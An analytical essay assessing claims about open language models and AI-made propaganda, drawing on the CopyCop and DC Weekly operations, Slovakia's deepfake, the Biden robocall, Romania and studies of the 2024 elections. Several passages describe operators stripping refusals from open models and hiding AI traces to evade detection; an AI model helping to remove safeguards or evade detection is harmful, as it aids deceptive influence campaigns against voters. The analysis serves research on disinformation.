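Matthew Salganik asked Kapoor and Narayanan whether malicious use was harder to detect than non-malicious use. He pointed out that wildlife biologists adjust their counts for species that are harder to spot. Nobody knows the detection rate for propaganda, so two documented cases could mean about two operations if investigators catch nearly every one that uses an open model, or about twenty if they catch one in ten.

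Narayanan, replying below the post in AI as Normal Technology, called the worry "theoretically possible" but implausible. He wrote that programs that detect AI-written text make mistakes on single passages but do fairly well in aggregate, and that evading them might cost more than writing by hand. Three months later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Kapoor called such programs "inaccurate" and noted that OpenAI's own missed about three-quarters of AI text.

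The two statements can both be true. Suppose a classifier flags 25 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text. If people wrote all of a set of 10,000 posts, it will flag about 500. If AI wrote a tenth of them, it will flag about 700, which is clearly more. But if AI wrote only one in a thousand, it will flag about 502, and a difference that small could be chance. A covert network is a tiny part of a large platform, so this method would probably miss it. The same classifier would work well on a group of accounts that someone already suspected.

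Leaked instructions and stray messages from the models revealed that DC Weekly, CopyCop and the reply network used AI. The reply network had been posting for eight months when Linvill and Warren published, and they found no sign that X had suspended any of its accounts. Because mistakes exposed all three, these cases are a sample of careless operators, and operators can learn to hide their use of AI. As early as June 2024, Recorded Future saw fewer traces of AI in CopyCop's articles and took this as an attempt to hide it.

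Misuse of open models is harder to detect because their developers can't monitor it as OpenAI does with its own models. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes how OpenAI closed accounts linked to several campaigns, and reports that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. Public reports will therefore tend to understate the use of open models relative to closed ones, and the test in "The LLaMA is out of the bag" (March 2023) depended on the number of such reports.

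A story that millions of people see is likely to attract fact-checkers, even if they can't tell what wrote it. So the lack of reports is weak evidence that propagandists weren't using open models, but better evidence that no campaign using them had a large and obvious effect.

### What did open models add?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this. The analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

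Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. Musser's study of disinformation was clear about the threat and its assumptions, but said little about existing defences and did not show that cheaper content has any effect in the real world. Kapoor and colleagues thought the cost of distribution, which Musser's study left out, was "likely to overshadow" the cost of content, but they gave no figures. Their paper works through the full framework only for finding software flaws, where it found a low marginal risk, and for fake sexual images, where it found a considerable one.

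AI more than doubled DC Weekly's output compared with copying by hand, but the site used a closed model, so the increase can't be credited to open models. CopyCop gained mainly independence by using open models instead of closed ones. Its suppliers could no longer cut it off, and Clint Watts, who heads Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told The Washington Post that producing content in-house also made detection less likely.

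This independence required the network to have a server and somewhere to keep it, and may have made its text worse. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions, which would explain why CopyCop's sites published a chatbot's confused questions about what its operators wanted. This was a drawback of the small altered models of 2024, and better open models should reduce it.

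The March post compared LLaMA with GPT-J and found LLaMA only slightly better. But if analysts compare every new open model with the one before, each release can look harmless even when the total change over several years is large. Comparing today's models with the tools of 2022 would avoid this, though it would not help a developer judge whether holding back one more release would do any good.

### The test changes

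In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan looked back at the LLaMA leak in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on election deepfakes. They wrote that "we have not seen evidence of large-scale voter persuasion" attributed to LLaMA or other language models. In March 2023 they had asked whether anyone would report malicious misuse. Linvill and Warren published such a report in September 2024, and The Washington Post published one in October, but the essay discusses neither.

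The new test suits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument better. If distribution is the bottleneck, one would expect propagandists to adopt a cheap writing tool and get little from it, which is roughly what happened. Reports of use were never a good test of that claim. But they had proposed that test themselves, and they did not tell readers that they had replaced it with one much harder for their critics to meet.

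This test may even be too hard to pass. In June 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves noted that studies found no meaningful effect of Russia's 2016 social media accounts on attitudes, polarisation or voting. Those accounts were run by human troll farms, whose costs Marcus expected AI to cut. If the best-known influence operation of the past decade would also fail the test, an AI campaign's failure is weak evidence about whether AI has made propaganda more effective. A more informative test would compare the audiences of similar operations before and after they adopted AI. Wack and colleagues came closest to this with DC Weekly, but they measured what the site published and how survey participants responded to it, and had no readership figures.

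## What did the elections of 2023 and 2024 show?

People used generative AI in most of the countries that voted in 2024, but researchers have found no good evidence that AI-made disinformation decided a national election in 2023 or 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this. It is harder to say whether they were right about the reason, because the difficulty of reaching voters is only one of several things that could have kept the damage small.

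### Slovakia and Argentina

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to a journalist about rigging the vote. The conversation never took place. The recording spread on social networks and in chain emails, and tens of thousands of people heard it, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Both supposed speakers quickly denied it, but the country was in its pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss the campaign. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and commentators wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

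Much of the suspicion came from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. But exit polls question people who have just voted, so they should have picked up any votes the recording changed. A likelier explanation for the error, given in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), is that many of Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and won't talk to them. The recording also fit what many Slovaks already believed. Before the election, only 18 per cent trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

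Fico's party won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. The recording would have had to move some 75,000 people from Šimečka's party to Fico's to produce that lead, which is hard to believe of a clip with tens of thousands of listeners. Its audience may have been larger, since prominent politicians shared it and it also circulated on Telegram, where listeners are hard to count. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip brought disenchanted voters out for Fico, but describes its own analysis as speculative. As with the Pentagon hoax, much of the audience came through people who already had a following.

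In Argentina's election later that year, both main candidates openly used AI to make memes that showed themselves as strong and their opponent as weak or out of touch. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's 2025 review of the evidence on AI and elections, compares these memes to old political cartoons and posters. It cites reporting that the campaigns' AI images were either labelled or too obviously fake to fool anyone. AI made campaign material quicker to produce, and the material could be useful without deceiving voters.

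### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

In a December 2024 study published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's collection of known uses of AI in that year's elections. They judged whether each use was meant to deceive and, for each deceptive one, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

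Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and without those the figure is 39 of 74. Of 22 uses by candidates or their supporters, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, typed messages that a clone of his voice read out. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted chatbots that gave voters wrong answers as non-deceptive, since nobody intended the errors, so a non-deceptive case could still be harmful.

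Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make with actors, editors or Photoshop experts. At $300 apiece, the whole set would have cost less than $12,000. Their estimates would have to be far too low for any of these fakes to have been too expensive for a political campaign. The estimates are less useful against Marcus's worry about volume, because they cover only the fakes that people made and reporters found. At the same price, someone who wanted a thousand different fakes would save about $300,000 by using AI.

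### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of homes received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging voters to stay home and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, later admitted arranging it. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone the voice, the New Hampshire Union Leader (2025) reports. The magician said the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to Tuquero (2024) in *‘Not the AI election’*.

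Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have recorded the call about as easily, since the message was fixed. The price supports their argument, because Kramer hired a person anyway and an impersonator would probably have charged a roughly similar fee.

Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone at home. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed to Biden's wide victory as a write-in candidate. To be fooled, a voter had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. One recipient, a long-standing member of the League of Women Voters, told the court that the voice sounded like Biden's but the message made no sense. She worried, however, that people with less experience would believe it.

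Kapoor and Narayanan cite the $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as a sign that existing rules on robocalls already cover such cases. The FCC (2024) proposed it for disguising the caller's number, an offence that has nothing to do with AI. The rules have proved weaker in practice. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer, the man behind the fake, of all 22 criminal charges (NHPR, 2025). He has refused to pay the fine or the $22,500 that a federal court awarded to three voters (Insurance Journal, 2025). The regulator had more success with Lingo Telecom, the company that delivered the calls, which agreed to pay $1 million.

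### Cheap fakes

A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing, relabelling or staging footage. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In the United States, an actor in a staged video accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The WIRED collection included a video that its compilers thought was AI-generated but that actually showed a hired actor.

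Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, that cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made content seven to one in the 2024 American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* gives a final count of 941 false claims, of which 6 per cent, or about 56, involved AI. Another 147, more than twice as many, were assertions with no evidence attached.

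These ratios are based on the number of falsehoods, not the number of people who saw them, and they depend on fact-checkers recognising AI content. A Microsoft report from August 2024 is better evidence because it covers actors who had tried AI and could compare it with older methods. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft found that nearly all of the actors it followed had tried to use AI content, but that many had "pivoted back" to simple edits, mislabelled material and the logos of trusted organisations. Still, the return to simpler methods mainly supports the March 2023 claim that lies were already cheap to make, and doesn't show that distribution is what limits their spread.

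### What the count could miss

The WIRED list relied on cases that had become public, mostly through the press. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, but they point out that a German Marshall Fund list begun in September 2023 is about the same size, with 133 entries. A later and larger count by IPIE, an international panel of researchers, appears in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), which covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024.

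The panel classed 69 per cent of its incidents as harmful (IPIE, 2025), but this figure is not directly comparable with the half that Kapoor and Narayanan judged deceptive. A chatbot's wrong answer can be harmful without being deceptive, and the panel's classification reflects how the media portrayed each incident, which probably favours alarming accounts. However, the panel also found that 46 per cent of incidents had no known source, which is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's method because it is hard to judge what an anonymous person intended.

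A count of incidents also gives equal weight to an obscure meme and a video with millions of views. It captures recordings and images, which a reporter can point to, much better than text. The reply network that the Clemson researchers studied posted 130,000 times but would count as one incident at most. This is a serious gap in a study that looks back at the LLaMA leak, because LLaMA could write text but not make deepfakes.

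### Fear of being caught

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. Their paper is called *Generative Propaganda*, as is the separate DC Weekly study. In India they interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers as well as fact-checkers and journalists, but in Taiwan they interviewed only people who defend against propaganda.

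They found few deepfakes, which they defined narrowly as portrayals that attack someone and hide the use of AI. Many other AI portrayals flattered their subject or were plainly artificial. One Indian consultant made a candidate's picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI, and said people who understood the message didn't care whether the image was real.

Daepp and her colleagues attribute the shortage to creators' fear of arrest, defamation charges and losing clients, rather than to any difficulty with distribution. Indian campaigns could hire influencers, pay content farms that build up audiences for sale, or message voters directly on encrypted apps. The researchers also think that a fake has to fit what people already find plausible, which limits the occasions for using one. As part of their evidence, they report that Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made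 with ElevenLabs software after the company introduced a fee of about $1 a month. A payment account identifies the user, which is more likely to deter a political campaign than the fee itself.

They add that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely in the same period, even though this material also had to get past the platforms. Its makers have little reputation to protect, and scammers are already breaking the law. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair to Kapoor and Narayanan, because their argument doesn't cover sexual images and a scammer can pay for advertising with the victims' money.

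The two sides may also be closer on distribution than they appear. If campaigns pay influencers and content farms, distribution costs money, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan said in June 2023. Daepp and her colleagues show that a well-funded campaign can pay to get past the bottleneck, but they give no prices, so one can't tell from their interviews whether reach still costs more than content. There is also some reason to be cautious about the creators' accounts, since people who talk to researchers about propaganda are likely to present themselves as careful.

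The interviews are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI does "nothing" to reduce the cost of distribution. An Indian influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions paid workers posted, because fact-checkers notice a sponsored hashtag when the posts all sound alike. In Taiwan, defenders had long spotted influence operations by their mistakes in converting Simplified to Traditional Chinese characters, and AI removes these mistakes. Content farms there were also moving from text to video, which is harder to search and monitor. In each case AI helps the content avoid detection long enough for people to see it. The fears that restrain an Indian influencer also don't apply to foreign states or people running anonymous accounts.

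### Other assessments of 2024

Some of the best evidence on what voters received comes from an Indian study cited by Simon and Altay. Researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, about 1 per cent. The sample came from what people were sending one another, so it avoids the bias of press reports. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the institute found "far higher" but still moderate volumes in the United States.

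In January 2025, the institute told a British parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell gives two main reasons. AI accounted for little of the misleading content in circulation, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The second reason is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand.

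Meta reported similar findings. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the major elections. Covert networks had made "only incremental" productivity gains from AI, and most of those that Meta removed had struggled to build real audiences. Meta has an interest in this conclusion because it runs the platforms and releases the models. But the networks' difficulty in building audiences is what one would expect if distribution were the bottleneck, and it matches what outside researchers found with CopyCop's bulk articles.

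Another possibility is that the precautions worked. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President Biden. ChatGPT refused more than 250,000, according to an NBC News report that Tuquero cites. Experts who spoke to Tuquero gave some credit to such refusals and to new laws on AI in elections, which sixteen states had passed. If they are right, the alarm that Kapoor and Narayanan considered excessive helped to prevent the harm that people feared. But refusals can't have stopped anyone willing to run an open image model, and many of the requests were probably jokes. The refusals are more likely to have deterred casual users than professional propagandists.

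Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have been visible in polls or turnout, even with poor data. That seems right, although Slovakia shows how easily people can mistake a polling error for such an effect. Simon and Altay accept that subtler influence could have gone unnoticed, and that firm conclusions need "(much) better data".

Some of the harm came from people expecting deepfakes. Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. In Britain, a candidate whose profile picture looked edited received online abuse after a rumour that the candidate did not exist. Neither case required anyone to make a fake, so a count of deepfakes would include neither.

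### Romania

In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled it on 6 December, two days before the run-off was due. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active shortly before the vote, as well as payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu.

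The allegations concerned coordinated accounts, paid promotion and TikTok's recommendations, and barely involved AI-made content. If they are right, the organisers put their effort into reaching people, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Language models could have written some of the accounts' comments without anyone noticing, but the campaign didn't depend on a convincing fake. The case also shows that the difficulty of reaching people is only a limited safeguard, since someone with enough money and accounts may overcome it. Nobody knows how many votes the operation won, and Georgescu may have had more genuine support than the polls suggested.

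### Since 2024

The methods changed somewhat in 2025. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, found that people used AI for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. It also found that some political parties were making the problem worse, as were attempts to plant false information in the data that chatbots draw on. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that partisans will accept crude fakes, better ones should matter little. Planting falsehoods in chatbots, as Dougan hoped to do, is a more serious challenge to their argument.

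The main assessments of the 2024 elections appeared one to eight months after the American vote, so it is still early to judge the midterms of November 2026 by the same standard. Most of the texts from the campaign that used a chatbot went unanswered, which suggests that getting people's attention was still difficult, but this is only one campaign, and it provides little evidence about deepfakes.
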